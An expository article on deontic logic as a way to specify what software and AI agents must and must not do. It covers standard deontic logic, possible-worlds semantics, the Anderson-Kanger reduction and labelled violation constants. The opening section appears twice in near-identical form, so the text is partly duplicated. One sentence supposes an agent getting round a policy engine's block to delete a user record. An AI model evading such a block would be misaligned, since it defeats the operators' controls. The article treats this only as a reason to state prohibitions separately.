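# Prohibition and obligation as operators for specifying what agents must not do and must do

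## Laws about events and the three operators that express them

Prohibition and obligation are operators of deontic logic, the study of duty and permission. Each goes in front of a description of a possible event to state that a set of rules forbids or requires it, as in "it is forbidden that the clerk opens the letter" and "it is obligatory that the clerk opens the letter". A third operator, permission, marks what the rules do not forbid. Philosophers devised these operators to study ethics and law. Since the late 1980s computer scientists have also used them to specify how databases, programs and groups of interacting programs ought to behave.

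The rules govern agents, meaning any person, program or robot whose actions fall under a rule. Computer scientists often define agents more narrowly. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, quote a classical definition by Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, in which an agent is a computer system that sits in an environment and acts there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. The wider sense is more useful for laws, since a human clerk and a ten-line script can delete the same file. Someone must still be responsible for the deletion. As Wieringa and Meyer observe in *Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints*, deontic logic intuitively presupposes an actor who takes actions and is responsible for fulfilling obligations.

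An event is something that happens at a time and can be recorded, such as the deletion of a particular file at two minutes past nine. "Deleting a file" names a type of event, which may have thousands of instances or none. Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1956, reprinted from 1951) likewise distinguishes theft from individual thefts, and holds that words like "forbidden" apply to theft. A law, which much of the literature calls a norm, is a rule about which types of event must or must not happen, but whether it has been violated depends on what happened on a particular occasion. A history, which computer scientists also call a trace, is the sequence of events that happened, in time order. A history violates a law if it contains an event that the law forbids, or if an event that the law requires does not happen in the required time.

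Two laws will serve as examples from here on.

> Law A: no agent may delete a user record.
>
> Law B: an agent that reads a regulated dataset must log the access within 60 seconds.

Laws A and B both come from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way of governing AI agents that use large language models to plan and call other software to act. Law A is the simplest prohibition among the paper's sample policies. In the paper, Law B applies to a human compliance officer, and the only change here is to extend it to every agent. Law A involves one type of event and has no time limit. Law B involves two types of event. Reading the dataset creates the duty, and logging the access within 60 seconds fulfils it.

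A short history shows both laws at work:

- 09:00:00, an agent reads a regulated dataset
- 09:00:40, it logs that access
- 09:05:00, it deletes a user record
- 09:10:00, it reads the dataset again

If nothing else happens until noon, the history contains one violation of Law A, the deletion, and one violation of Law B, because no log entry followed the second reading. The agent met the duty from the first reading with 20 seconds to spare. Each reading creates a new duty, so the same agent can fulfil Law B and then violate it ten minutes later.

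An obligatory act is one an agent ought to do, a forbidden act is one it must not do, and a permitted act is one it may do. Von Wright left "permitted" undefined and defined the other two in terms of it. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted. For example, nobody may steal, so theft is forbidden. An act is obligatory if its negation is forbidden. Nobody may disobey the law, so obeying it is obligatory. He called an act "indifferent" if one may either do it or leave it undone, such as smoking in a smoking compartment. Indifferent acts are only some of the permitted ones, since obligatory acts are also permitted but may not be left undone.

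The usual symbols are O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. Law A becomes F(delete a user record). Law B needs its condition in front, so it becomes "after an agent reads a regulated dataset, O(log the access within 60 seconds)". Joshi and colleagues pair their version of Law A with a permission for any agent to read a public document, written P(read a public document). An agent can't violate this permission, whether it never reads a public document or reads one every hour. Because only prohibitions and obligations can be violated, permission plays a smaller part in what follows.

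Permission does matter for actions that no rule covers. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", as von Wright defines it, an agent may do any of these actions. Joshi and colleagues' system instead denies every action for which it finds no explicit permission. Under that default, Law A is redundant unless another policy gives agents a permission broad enough to cover deleting user records.

### Hard and soft constraints

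A programmer might suggest removing the delete command, which would make the operator in Law A unnecessary. This treats the law as what database designers call a hard constraint, a property that the data and behaviour of a system must always have, so that any state without it is an error. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* (Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, 1996) gives the examples that a person's age never decreases and that no employee holds a temporary and a permanent contract with the same employer at the same time. A designer who assumes that these properties always hold in the world can safely build a system that rejects data contradicting them.

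Other properties are merely desirable. A salary should never go down, a borrower should return a library book within three weeks, and a bank account should not fall below zero. Each of these is sometimes violated, and a database that rules out violations in advance cannot record them. Meyer and colleagues call such properties soft constraints, and trace the recognition that specifications need them to *Specifying dynamic and deontic integrity constraints* (Wieringa, Meyer and Weigand, 1989). They hold that the system must be able to represent violations as violations, and that this is part of its purpose. A library, for example, has little control over its borrowers, so it needs to be able to record that a book is late.

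*The Inheritance of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints* (Wieringa, Weigand and colleagues, 1991) states the library rule in two ways. In one formula, a person who borrows a book then has an obligation to return it within 30 days. In the other, a person who borrows a book necessarily returns it within 30 days. This second, hard version is false as a claim about libraries. As a constraint, it makes the database inconsistent as soon as a borrower keeps a book for 31 days, and in classical logic anything follows from an inconsistency. With the obligation in its place, the database stays consistent and records that this borrower has violated the rule. Further rules can then refer to the violation. The paper adds one that requires the borrower to pay two dollars, and another under which returning the book ends the state of violation but leaves the fine due.

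For the same authors, a specification contains only statements that are true in every possible state of the system. The statement that an age is at least zero can go in as it stands, because it follows from the meaning of the word "age". The statement that an age is below 100 is empirical and has exceptions, so they advise setting such limits wide enough that no exception turns up during the system's useful life. The statement that a balance is at least zero is a norm, and widening the limit would not help, because the purpose of the norm is to catch the accounts that fall short. They therefore include the statement that the norm exists, which is true even in states where someone has overdrawn an account.

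Law B can be written as a hard constraint or as an obligation. As a hard constraint, it means that a log entry follows every reading of the dataset within 60 seconds. If an agent reads the dataset while the logging service is down, no entry appears and the specification contradicts the history. As an obligation, Law B remains true in that case, but the agent has violated it. A further law can then attach a consequence, for instance that the agent must notify a supervisor.

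McNamara and Prakken grant in *Introduction*, an overview of deontic logic and its uses, that many rules about access to files are best enforced physically, as hard constraints. They see a case for deontic laws where users resist being forced into a rigid pattern and the main concern is to detect bad behaviour. They also point out that an implementation can deviate from its specification and that outside factors can cause errors, which seems to me the stronger reason for Law A.

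## Laws about events and the three operators that express them

Prohibition and obligation are operators of deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies duty and permission. Each goes before a description of a possible event and gives the event's status under a set of rules, as in "it is forbidden that the clerk opens the letter" or "it is obligatory that the clerk opens the letter". A third operator, permission, marks what the rules do not forbid. Philosophers devised these operators to study ethics and law. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have also used them to specify how databases, programs and groups of interacting programs should behave.

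The rules govern agents. An agent is any person, program or robot whose actions fall under a rule. Computer scientists often use a narrower definition. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, quote a classical one by Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, who define an agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and acts there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. The wider sense is more useful for laws, since a human clerk and a script can delete the same file. Someone must still answer for the deletion, though. Wieringa and Meyer observe in *Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints* that deontic logic intuitively presupposes an actor who acts and is responsible for fulfilling obligations.

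An event is something that happens at a particular time and can be recorded, such as someone deleting a particular file at two minutes past nine. "Deleting a file" names a type of event, which may have thousands of instances or none. A law, which much of the literature calls a norm, is a rule about which events must or must not happen. Laws apply to types of event, but they are violated by what happens on particular occasions. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1956), in *Deontic Logic*, the reprint of a 1951 paper, made the same distinction between theft and individual thefts, and held that words like "forbidden" apply to theft. A history, which computer scientists also call a trace, is the sequence of events that happened, in time order. A history violates a law if it contains an event that the law forbids, or if an event that the law requires does not happen in time.

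Two laws will serve as examples from here on.

> Law A: no agent may delete a user record.
>
> Law B: an agent that reads a regulated dataset must log the access within 60 seconds.

Both laws come from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to govern AI agents that use large language models to plan and then call on other software to act. Law A, the simplest prohibition among the paper's sample policies, involves one type of event and no time limit. The paper's version of Law B applies to a human compliance officer, and the only change here is that the duty extends to every agent. Law B involves two types of event. Reading the dataset brings the duty into force, and logging the access within 60 seconds discharges it.

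A short history shows both laws at work:

- 09:00:00, an agent reads a regulated dataset
- 09:00:40, it logs that access
- 09:05:00, it deletes a user record
- 09:10:00, it reads the dataset again

If nothing else happens until noon, the history contains two violations. The deletion violates Law A, and the lack of a log entry after the second reading violates Law B. The agent met the duty from the first reading with 20 seconds to spare. Each reading creates a new duty, so the same agent can fulfil Law B and violate it ten minutes later.

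The obligatory is what an agent ought to do, the forbidden is what it must not do, and the permitted is what it may do. Von Wright left "permitted" undefined and defined the other two in terms of it. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, so theft is forbidden because nobody may steal. An act is obligatory if its negation is forbidden, so obeying the law is obligatory because nobody may disobey it. He called an act indifferent if one may either do it or leave it undone, and his example was smoking in a smoking compartment. All indifferent acts are permitted, but an obligatory act is permitted without being indifferent, because one may not omit it.

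The usual symbols are O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. Law A becomes F(delete a user record). Law B needs its condition first, so it becomes "after an agent reads a regulated dataset, O(log the access within 60 seconds)". Joshi and colleagues pair their version of Law A with a permission for any agent to read a public document, written P(read a public document). An agent can read a public document every hour or never read one without violating this permission, because only prohibitions and obligations can be violated.

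Permission does matter when no rule covers an action. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", as von Wright defines it, an agent may do anything the laws don't cover. Joshi and colleagues instead have the system deny every action that isn't explicitly permitted. Under that default, Law A is redundant unless another policy gives agents a permission broad enough to cover deleting user records.

### Hard and soft constraints

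A programmer might ask why Law A needs an operator when one could remove the delete command instead. This treats the law as what database designers call a hard constraint, a property that the data and behaviour of a system must always have, so that any state without it is an error. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* (Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, 1996) gives the examples that a person's age never decreases and that no employee holds a temporary and a permanent contract with the same employer at the same time. A designer who assumes that these properties always hold in the world can safely build a system that rejects any data that violates them.

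Other properties are merely desirable. A salary should never go down, a borrower should return a library book within three weeks, and a bank account should not fall below zero. Each of these sometimes fails, and a database that rules out the failure cannot record it when it happens. Meyer and colleagues call such properties soft constraints, and credit the idea of specifying them to Wieringa, Meyer and Weigand (1989), in *Specifying dynamic and deontic integrity constraints*. In their view, the system must be able to represent violations as violations, and doing so is part of its purpose. A library, for example, has little control over its borrowers, so its system should be able to record that a book is late.

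*The Inheritance of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints* (Wieringa, Weigand and colleagues, 1991) states the library rule in two ways. In one formula, a person who borrows a book then has an obligation to return it within 30 days. In the other, the person necessarily returns it within 30 days. This second, hard version is plainly false of libraries. Used as a database constraint, it makes the database inconsistent as soon as a borrower keeps a book for 31 days, and in classical logic anything follows from an inconsistency. With the obligation instead, the database stays consistent and records that this borrower has violated this rule. Further rules can then refer to the violation. Wieringa and colleagues add one under which the borrower must pay two dollars, and another under which returning the book ends the state of violation, though the fine remains due.

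In the same paper, a specification contains only statements that are true in every possible state of the system. The statement that an age is at least zero follows from the meaning of the word "age", so it can be included as it stands. The statement that an age is below 100 is empirical and has exceptions, so the paper recommends setting such limits wide enough that no exception turns up during the system's useful life. The requirement that a balance be at least zero is a norm, and widening the limit would not help, because the norm is meant to catch the accounts that fall short. The paper's solution is to include the statement that the norm exists, which is true in every state, including those in which someone has overdrawn an account.

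Written as a hard constraint, Law B asserts that a log entry follows every reading of the dataset within 60 seconds. If the logging service is down when an agent reads the dataset, no entry appears and the specification contradicts the history. If Law B is written as an obligation, it stays in force and does not contradict the history. The agent has violated it, and a further law can attach a consequence, such as requiring the agent to notify a supervisor.

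McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, an overview of deontic logic and its uses, grant that hard constraints, which enforce a rule physically, are best for many rules about access to files. They see a case for deontic laws where users are reluctant to follow a rigid pattern and the main concern is detecting bad behaviour. They also point out that an implementation can deviate from its specification and that outside factors can cause errors. These possibilities matter most for Law A. The policy engine of Joshi and colleagues blocks forbidden actions before they happen, but the prohibition is still worth stating separately. If an agent finds a way round the block, the deletion violates a known law, whereas a specification that treated deletions as impossible would not describe what went wrong.

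### From Mally to multi-agent systems

The first formal system of deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally created in 1926, did not allow for violations, although he did not intend that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), comparisons between duty and necessity go back at least to the tenth century in Islamic thought. Mally recalled that everybody was using the word "self-determination" in 1919, and that his attempt to get clear about it led him to the concept of ought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, which Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) revised in January, sets out his five axioms and what became of them.

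Mally wrote !A for "A ought to be the case". Three of his axioms, together with ordinary propositional logic, are enough to break the system. The axioms are that some U is unconditionally obligatory, that if a thing ought to be the case then so ought whatever it implies, and that U does not require its own negation. The problem arises because Mally used material implication, on which "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false or Y is true, even if X and Y are unrelated.

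Suppose that some A is the case. Then "if U then A" is true because A is true, and U ought to be the case, so A ought to be the case. Now suppose that A ought to be the case but is not. Because A is false, it materially implies every statement, including the negation of U. The negation of U therefore ought to be the case, which the axiom about U excludes. So A ought to be the case exactly when it is the case.

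The mathematician Karl Menger published this result in 1939. He remarked that the sign ! was superfluous, since one could insert or cancel it anywhere in a formula. Mally had noticed several odd consequences and defended them as truths about "correct willing", but almost all later deontic logicians have sided with Menger. For Law A, the collapse would mean that any user record an agent deletes ought to have been deleted. Every law would be a hard constraint, and "ought" would add no meaning.

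Von Wright's 1951 paper started the subject afresh, and McNamara and Prakken date deontic logic as an academic discipline from it. Von Wright modelled his operators on the logic of necessity and possibility: the obligatory corresponds to the necessary, the permitted to the possible, and the forbidden to the impossible. The correspondence fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but much of what is obligatory never happens. Logicians therefore dropped the principle that whatever is obligatory is true and kept the weaker principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The resulting system, now known as standard deontic logic, explains the operators in terms of possible worlds.

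Computer scientists came to deontic logic with different concerns. In 1987 Khosla and Maibaum added deontic operators to a logic of actions to specify computer systems, including systems that must recover from their own faults. In *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, Meyer dates his own system, which underlies the library examples, to 1988. The first international workshop on deontic logic in computer science met in Amsterdam in December 1991. *Review of deontic logic in computer science*, an AI researcher's review of the resulting book, describes how the reviewer was somewhat surprised to find common ground over the book with a visiting specialist in distributed systems.

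The operators found another use in multi-agent systems, where several fairly independent programs interact without a central design. Because the programs have different goals, nobody can guarantee in advance that they will all behave as desired. AI agents now raise the same problem. Joshi and colleagues argue that Rego and Cedar, two languages companies use to write access rules, can express permissions and prohibitions but have no construct for obligations. Law A is easy to write in either language. For Law B, the policy writer has to write a separate rule that checks whether a logging event occurred, and then link the two rules by hand.

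### Telling the two kinds of law apart

Written laws aren't marked with F or O, and their grammar is a poor guide to which operator applies. "Agents must refrain from deleting user records" contains "must" but is the same prohibition as Law A. A better, though rough, test is to imagine that one event of the type the law is about happens in the circumstances the law covers. The law is a prohibition if that event would break it and an obligation if the event would satisfy it.

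Deleting one user record breaks Law A, while one log entry made 40 seconds after a reading satisfies Law B for that reading. The test must be applied to the event that the law demands, which in Law B is the logging. It gives no answer for the reading, because reading the dataset neither breaks nor satisfies Law B and only triggers the duty to log.

The test has a basis in the definitions given by Wieringa and colleagues, for whom an action is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation and obligatory if not doing it leads to one. It also sorts most of their examples easily. Returning the book satisfies the library's rule, so the rule is an obligation. The rule about bank balances takes a little more care because it describes a state, a balance of at least zero, rather than an event. One first has to find an event that breaks the rule, such as a withdrawal that takes the account below zero.

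A law against an omission is harder. "No agent may leave an access unlogged" is worded as a prohibition but appears to require exactly what Law B does. Whether an unlogged access is an event at all depends on how forbidding an event relates to requiring its absence.

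## The meaning of obligation and prohibition in standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) takes obligation as its one basic operator and defines prohibition and permission in terms of it. Its possible-worlds semantics dates from the late 1950s and early 1960s. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) call the name a misnomer because specialists no longer treat the system as a standard. They also list newer systems for reasoning about duties that arise from violations. SDL is still the usual point of comparison, and it is small enough to set out in full.

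### Axioms and rules

The language of SDL is ordinary propositional logic plus O. Letters such as p and q stand for sentences that are either true or false. The connectives are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then", the material implication that Mally also used. O can go in front of any sentence, even one that already contains an O. Von Wright's operators applied to acts, so he did not allow one operator inside another, as McNamara and Prakken note.

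To express the two example laws in this language, let d be the sentence "an agent deletes a user record" and let l be "the agent logs the access". Assume that the agent has already read the regulated dataset, so the duty in Law B is in force. This translation omits the 60 seconds because SDL cannot express time.

The system has three kinds of axiom and two rules of inference:

- **Tautologies.** Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
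- **K.** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- **No conflict.** Op → ¬O¬p
- **Modus ponens.** From p and p → q, infer q.
- **Necessitation.** If p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

The tautologies and modus ponens supply ordinary propositional reasoning. K means that if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, suppose it is obligatory that the agent logs the access, and also obligatory that if the agent logs the access, the log entry names the agent. Then it is obligatory that the log entry names the agent.

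According to the no-conflict axiom, a sentence and its negation are never both obligatory. A company might have one rule that forbids deleting any user record and another that requires staff to delete a customer's record on request. When a customer makes a request, deleting the record (d) and not deleting it (¬d) are both obligatory, so describing the situation in SDL produces a contradiction.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it makes O(d ∨ ¬d) a theorem but does not make Od follow from d. An axiom p → Op would make whatever happens obligatory, which is half of Mally's collapse. Even in its restricted form, the rule is odd because it requires an agent to either delete a record or not delete it, which no law needs to require. Von Wright rejected the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as mostly a convenience that places SDL among the well-studied "normal"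 modal logics. Uzquiano's lecture notes on deontic logic suggest a less strange reading, in which Op means that p follows from what the norms in force require. Logical truths are then obligatory only because they follow from anything. No agent can violate such an obligation, so it does no harm in a specification.

Necessitation and K together yield a rule often called RM: if p → q is a theorem, so is Op → Oq. Necessitation turns the theorem p → q into O(p → q), and K turns that into Op → Oq. For example, l ∧ ¬d implies l, so if an agent ought to log the access and not delete a record, it ought to log the access. RM also produces several results that look wrong when applied to written laws.

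Dropping the no-conflict axiom is not enough to make SDL allow conflicting rules, as Goble (2003) explains in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*. SDL also combines obligations, so Op and Oq give O(p ∧ q), and Od and O¬d give O(d ∧ ¬d). A contradiction implies every sentence, so by RM every sentence is obligatory. A company with one pair of conflicting rules would then have a duty to do everything, including a duty to leave accesses unlogged. Goble's alternative logic, P, drops both the combining principle and the no-conflict axiom, so Od and O¬d can hold together without making every sentence obligatory.

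### Defining prohibition and permission

SDL defines the other two operators as follows:

- Fp means O¬p. An event is forbidden if its absence is obligatory.
- Pp means ¬O¬p. An event is permitted if its absence is not obligatory.

Law A is written Fd, short for O¬d, and Law B is written Ol. Von Wright started from permission (P) instead, but defining O as ¬P¬ is just as easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia regards these definitions as natural but open to dispute. For laws about events, the dispute is over whether forbidding something means only requiring its absence.

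With these definitions, the no-conflict axiom can be written as Op → Pp, meaning that whatever is obligatory is permitted, or equivalently as ¬(Op ∧ Fp), meaning that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Every sentence is then exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or neither. Propositional logic alone guarantees that at least one of the three applies, and the no-conflict axiom ensures that no more than one does.

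### Acceptable worlds

The axioms fix how O behaves in proofs, but they don't explain when Op is true. For that, SDL uses possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things could be. The exact definition, as given by McNamara (2010), in *Kripke-Style Semantics for SDL*, has three ingredients:

- a non-empty set W of worlds;
- a relation A between worlds, where Aij means that world j is acceptable from the standpoint of world i;
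- an assignment V, which gives each sentence letter the set of worlds where it is true.

The relation A must be serial, which means that for every world i there is at least one world j with Aij. The operators then have these truth conditions at a world i:

- Op is true if p is true in every world acceptable from i.
- Fp is true if p is true in no world acceptable from i.
- Pp is true if p is true in at least one world acceptable from i.

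A world is acceptable from i if everything obligatory at i holds in it. Acceptability from i depends on the laws in force at i, which may differ from those in force at j. For example, worlds in which agents delete user records are not acceptable from a world with Law A, but they can be acceptable from a world where the company never adopted it.

K is true in every such model. If p → q and p both hold in all the acceptable worlds, so does q. Necessitation is safe because a theorem is true in every world and hence in every acceptable one. The no-conflict axiom needs the requirement that A is serial, and the proof is short:

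1. Suppose that Op is true at some world i. Then p is true in every world acceptable from i.
2. Because A is serial, at least one world is acceptable from i. Call it j. So p is true at j.
3. Suppose that O¬p were also true at i. Then ¬p would be true in every world acceptable from i, including j.
4. Both p and ¬p would be true at j, which is impossible. So O¬p is false at i, and ¬O¬p is true there.

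If A were not serial, some world i might have no acceptable worlds. Every sentence would then count as true in every acceptable world, because there would be no counterexample, so both Op and O¬p would be true at i. Conflicting laws produce Goble's collapse in this way, by leaving no world acceptable and so making everything obligatory.

SDL is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true in every world of every model of this kind, and complete, meaning that it can prove every formula that is true in all of them. One can therefore show that a statement does not follow from a set of laws by finding a model in which the laws hold and the statement fails.

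### A model with four worlds

The sentences d and l can be true or false in four combinations. Suppose each combination is a world, and the only world acceptable from any of the four is world 1, where the agent logs the access and deletes nothing. The relation is serial because every world has at least one acceptable world, namely world 1.

Whether Fd is true at world 4 depends on what happens in the worlds acceptable from world 4, not on what happens in world 4 itself. The only acceptable world is world 1, where d is false, so Fd is true at world 4. Since l is true in world 1, Ol is also true at world 4. The calculation is the same for the other three worlds, including world 1.

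| World | Is the access logged (l)? | Does an agent delete a record (d)? | Fd | Ol | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | true | true | none |
| 2 | yes | yes | true | true | Law A: Fd ∧ d |
| 3 | no | no | true | true | Law B: Ol ∧ ¬l |
| 4 | no | yes | true | true | Law A: Fd ∧ d; Law B: Ol ∧ ¬l |

If l refers to the second reading in the earlier example history, that history corresponds to world 4 by noon.

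Changing the laws changes which worlds are acceptable. If the company repeals Law B, world 3 becomes acceptable alongside world 1. Since l is true in one and false in the other, logging is now neither obligatory nor forbidden, a status von Wright calls indifferent. Fd remains true because neither world contains a deletion. If the company keeps Law A and adds a duty to delete a user record, an acceptable world would have to both contain a deletion and not contain one. No such world exists, so SDL has no model of these laws.

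World 4 contains two violations and world 3 only one, but SDL does not distinguish them because neither is acceptable. Goble studies a richer semantics in which each world has a ranking of worlds from better to worse. He proves that SDL is sound and complete for rankings that are reflexive, transitive and able to compare any two worlds they cover. He also shows that limiting the rankings to at most two tiers, the ideal worlds and the rest, adds no new theorems. Stating that an agent in world 4 has done worse than an agent in world 3 requires a more expressive language than SDL's.

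### Violation as a conjunction

SDL has to express a violation as a conjunction of two formulas, one about the law and one about the facts, because it has no operator for "a violation has occurred". Law B has been violated where Ol ∧ ¬l is true, and Law A where Fd ∧ d is true. Only the truth of the factual formula varies across the four worlds.

These conjunctions can be true, although they look like contradictions. At world 3, Ol is true because l is true at every world acceptable from world 3, and ¬l is true because l is false at world 3 itself, which is not one of those acceptable worlds. If every world had to be acceptable from itself, violations would be impossible, because l would have to be true wherever Ol was true.

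Treating both laws as obligations keeps all four worlds in this model and marks only world 1 as acceptable, whereas treating them as hard constraints would remove worlds 2, 3 and 4.

The conjunction yields too many violations when used to list them. Because l ∧ ¬d is true in world 1, O(l ∧ ¬d) is true in all four worlds. In world 3 the agent fails to log the access, so l ∧ ¬d is false there, and O(l ∧ ¬d) ∧ ¬(l ∧ ¬d) is true. This counts as another violation, although no one wrote a third law. There is no end to the obligatory sentences that fail in world 3. The table lists at most two violations per world because it includes only the formulas for Laws A and B.

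Ol is a statement about what the laws require, and it can be true because of one law, several laws or a consequence of laws. Broersen and colleagues call this a normative proposition and distinguish it from a norm, which on the mainstream view is neither true nor false. SDL formalizes normative propositions and includes no list of norms, so a designer who wants to count the laws an agent has broken must supply that list separately.

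### The Anderson-Kanger reduction

The American logician Alan Ross Anderson and the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently found a way to express obligation without a basic deontic operator. They used ordinary necessity, written □, together with one special sentence. In Anderson's version the special sentence is s, which can be read as "some law has been violated". The definition of obligation is then:

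> Op means □(¬p → s)

In words, p is obligatory if, necessarily, a violation occurs whenever p fails. Substituting ¬p for p gives the definition of prohibition:

> Fp means □(p → s)

An event is forbidden if, necessarily, a violation (s) occurs whenever the event happens. Anderson originally thought of s as a penalty. Smiley's *Relative necessity* summarises that version as saying that committing a forbidden action or omitting an obligatory one entails the penalty. An event p is permitted if it can happen without a violation, written ◇(p ∧ ¬s), where ◇ means "possibly".

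The reduction needs one axiom about s, ¬□s, which means that a violation is not inevitable. The no-conflict principle follows from this axiom. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, then □(¬p → s) and □(p → s) would both be true. Either p or ¬p is true in each possible world, so s would be true in all of them, which contradicts the axiom.

In the four-world model, let all four worlds be possible from each other and let s be true in worlds 2, 3 and 4. The agent fails to log the access in worlds 3 and 4, and s is true in both, so □(¬l → s) is true and the agent has an obligation to log. The agent deletes a record in worlds 2 and 4, where s is also true, so □(d → s) is true and deletion is forbidden. The acceptable worlds of SDL are the possible worlds where s is false, and the axiom ¬□s guarantees that there is always at least one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the reduced system proves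 exactly the same formulas of SDL's language as SDL does, provided that □ obeys only the weakest of the usual principles for necessity.

Most people expect what is necessary to be true, but adding this principle makes the reduced system stronger than SDL. Suppose s is false and Op is true in some possible world. Since Op means □(¬p → s), the principle makes ¬p → s true in that world. As s is false there, p must be true. Obligations are therefore met in every violation-free world, and O(Op → p) becomes a theorem, meaning that it ought to be the case that obligations are fulfilled.

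SDL cannot prove this formula. Suppose world j is acceptable from world i, and only a third world, k, is acceptable from j. If p is true in k and false in j, then p is obligatory at j but false there. So j is acceptable from i even though it contains a violation of its own laws. I think most writers of specifications would find that result absurd, and for anyone who does, the reduction improves on SDL by excluding it.

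The choice of □ also affects laws that an agent cannot obey. In the reduced system, Op implies ◇p, so whatever is obligatory is possible. If p were impossible, ¬p would hold in every possible world, and the obligation would make s true in all of them. Suppose the logging service is down when an agent reads the dataset. If □ covers only the worlds that remain possible during the outage, logging is impossible and Law B imposes no duty. For the agent to have violated Law B, □ must also cover worlds where the service works. The designer has to decide which worlds □ covers before writing the law, because the formula □(¬l → s) is the same in both cases.

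Other writers replace □ altogether. Lokhorst (2008) recounts in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* that Anderson himself defined obligation in 1967 with relevant implication, a stricter conditional that requires a connection between its two parts. Broersen and colleagues report a proposal by Davide Grossi to read "p is obligatory" as "¬p counts as a violation". In this version, an institution's rules make failing to log count as a violation, much as a rule can make cars count as vehicles.

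Critics have also asked whether the reduction explains what obligation is. If s means "some obligation has gone unfulfilled", the definition of obligation is circular. Reading s as a sanction avoids the circularity but leaves out duties that carry no penalty. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which translates deontic logic into a logic-programming language, gives the example of being kind to strangers and does without the violation constant. The objection matters less for a specification, because a designer who already knows the laws can use s to mark states in which an agent has broken one, even if no penalty follows and s does not explain what duty is.

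### Labelling the violation constant

A single constant still does not identify which violation occurred. In the four-world model, s is true in world 2, where an agent has deleted a record; in world 3, where the access is unlogged; and in world 4, where both have happened. A rule of the form "if s, the agent must restore the record from a backup" would apply in world 3, even though no record is missing there.

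The repair is to give each law its own constant. With s_A for Law A and s_B for Law B, the two laws become:

> Law A: □(d → s_A)
>
> Law B: □(¬l → s_B)

Now let s_A be true in worlds 2 and 4 and s_B in worlds 3 and 4. The duty to restore a record can then depend on s_A alone. In their library example, Meyer and colleagues similarly label a constant with the act of returning the book. The constant becomes true when the borrower fails to return the book, and the two-dollar fine depends on it. The labels also solve the problem of the unwritten third law, because a violation now counts only if it has its own constant.

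Labels also change how the logic handles conflict. Suppose Law C requires the agent to delete a user record, so that both □(¬d → s_C) and □(d → s_A) are true. Every possible world then contains a violation of Law A or Law C. This is consistent with the weaker requirement that neither violation is inevitable by itself. The specification can then describe the company's conflicting rules and identify which one the agent broke. Meyer and colleagues reach a similar result with several obligation operators, each with its own acceptable worlds. Obligations can then conflict only if they fall under different operators.

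A label that names only the act or only the law is still too coarse for some purposes. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) traces how the labels developed. Wieringa and Meyer's early systems labelled violations with the action. In 1994 Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa numbered them by norm, which let them handle some of the paradoxes about duties that arise from violations. But if an agent deletes one record and then another, s_A becomes true after the first deletion and stays true after the second, so it doesn't distinguish one violation from two. It also doesn't identify the agent responsible.

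Mellema and Dignum wanted agents in social simulations to react to each violation, so they replaced the constant with an operator that takes the norm, the agent and two times. One is the time when the conduct began to count as a violation, and the other is the time when the violation occurred. In their example, a person who throws litter in a plaza several times commits a new violation each time, and each violation can trigger its own duty to pick the litter up. The statement that a violation occurred stays true at all later times, and a separate operator records that the agent has repaired it. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) adds only the agent's name to the opposite constant, which is true when that agent's action was permitted. After several agents act at once, these constants show which of them followed the rules.

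Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that, under their definition of obligation, two obligations under the same norm with different deadlines cannot be in force at the same time. A tenant, for example, has no duty to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or the deadline for May has passed. This limit would affect Law B whenever an agent read the dataset twice within 60 seconds, because the second duty would begin before the first had expired. Some monitoring systems that they review create a separate instance of a norm each time it applies. Law B would then have one instance, and one possible violation, for each reading.

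## Whether forbidding an event is the same as requiring its absence

In standard deontic logic, forbidding an event is the same as requiring its absence by definition, since Fp is short for O¬p. Most approaches to deontic logic accept this equivalence, as Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues note in *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, variants of the definition go back at least to William of Ockham, and Leibniz gave it quite explicitly. A definition can still fail to match what people mean by "forbidden", so the equivalence needs an argument. The possible-worlds account provides one:

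1. What a law forbids or requires is a proposition, such as "an agent deletes a user record".
2. Every proposition p has a negation, ¬p, which is true in exactly those worlds where p is false.
3. Whether p is obligatory or forbidden depends only on whether it is true in every acceptable world or in none.
4. Therefore p is forbidden exactly when ¬p is obligatory.

The converse, that p is obligatory exactly when ¬p is forbidden, needs one more rule. F¬p is short for O¬¬p, so the logic must allow ¬¬p and p to replace each other after an O. SDL allows this for any two provably equivalent sentences.

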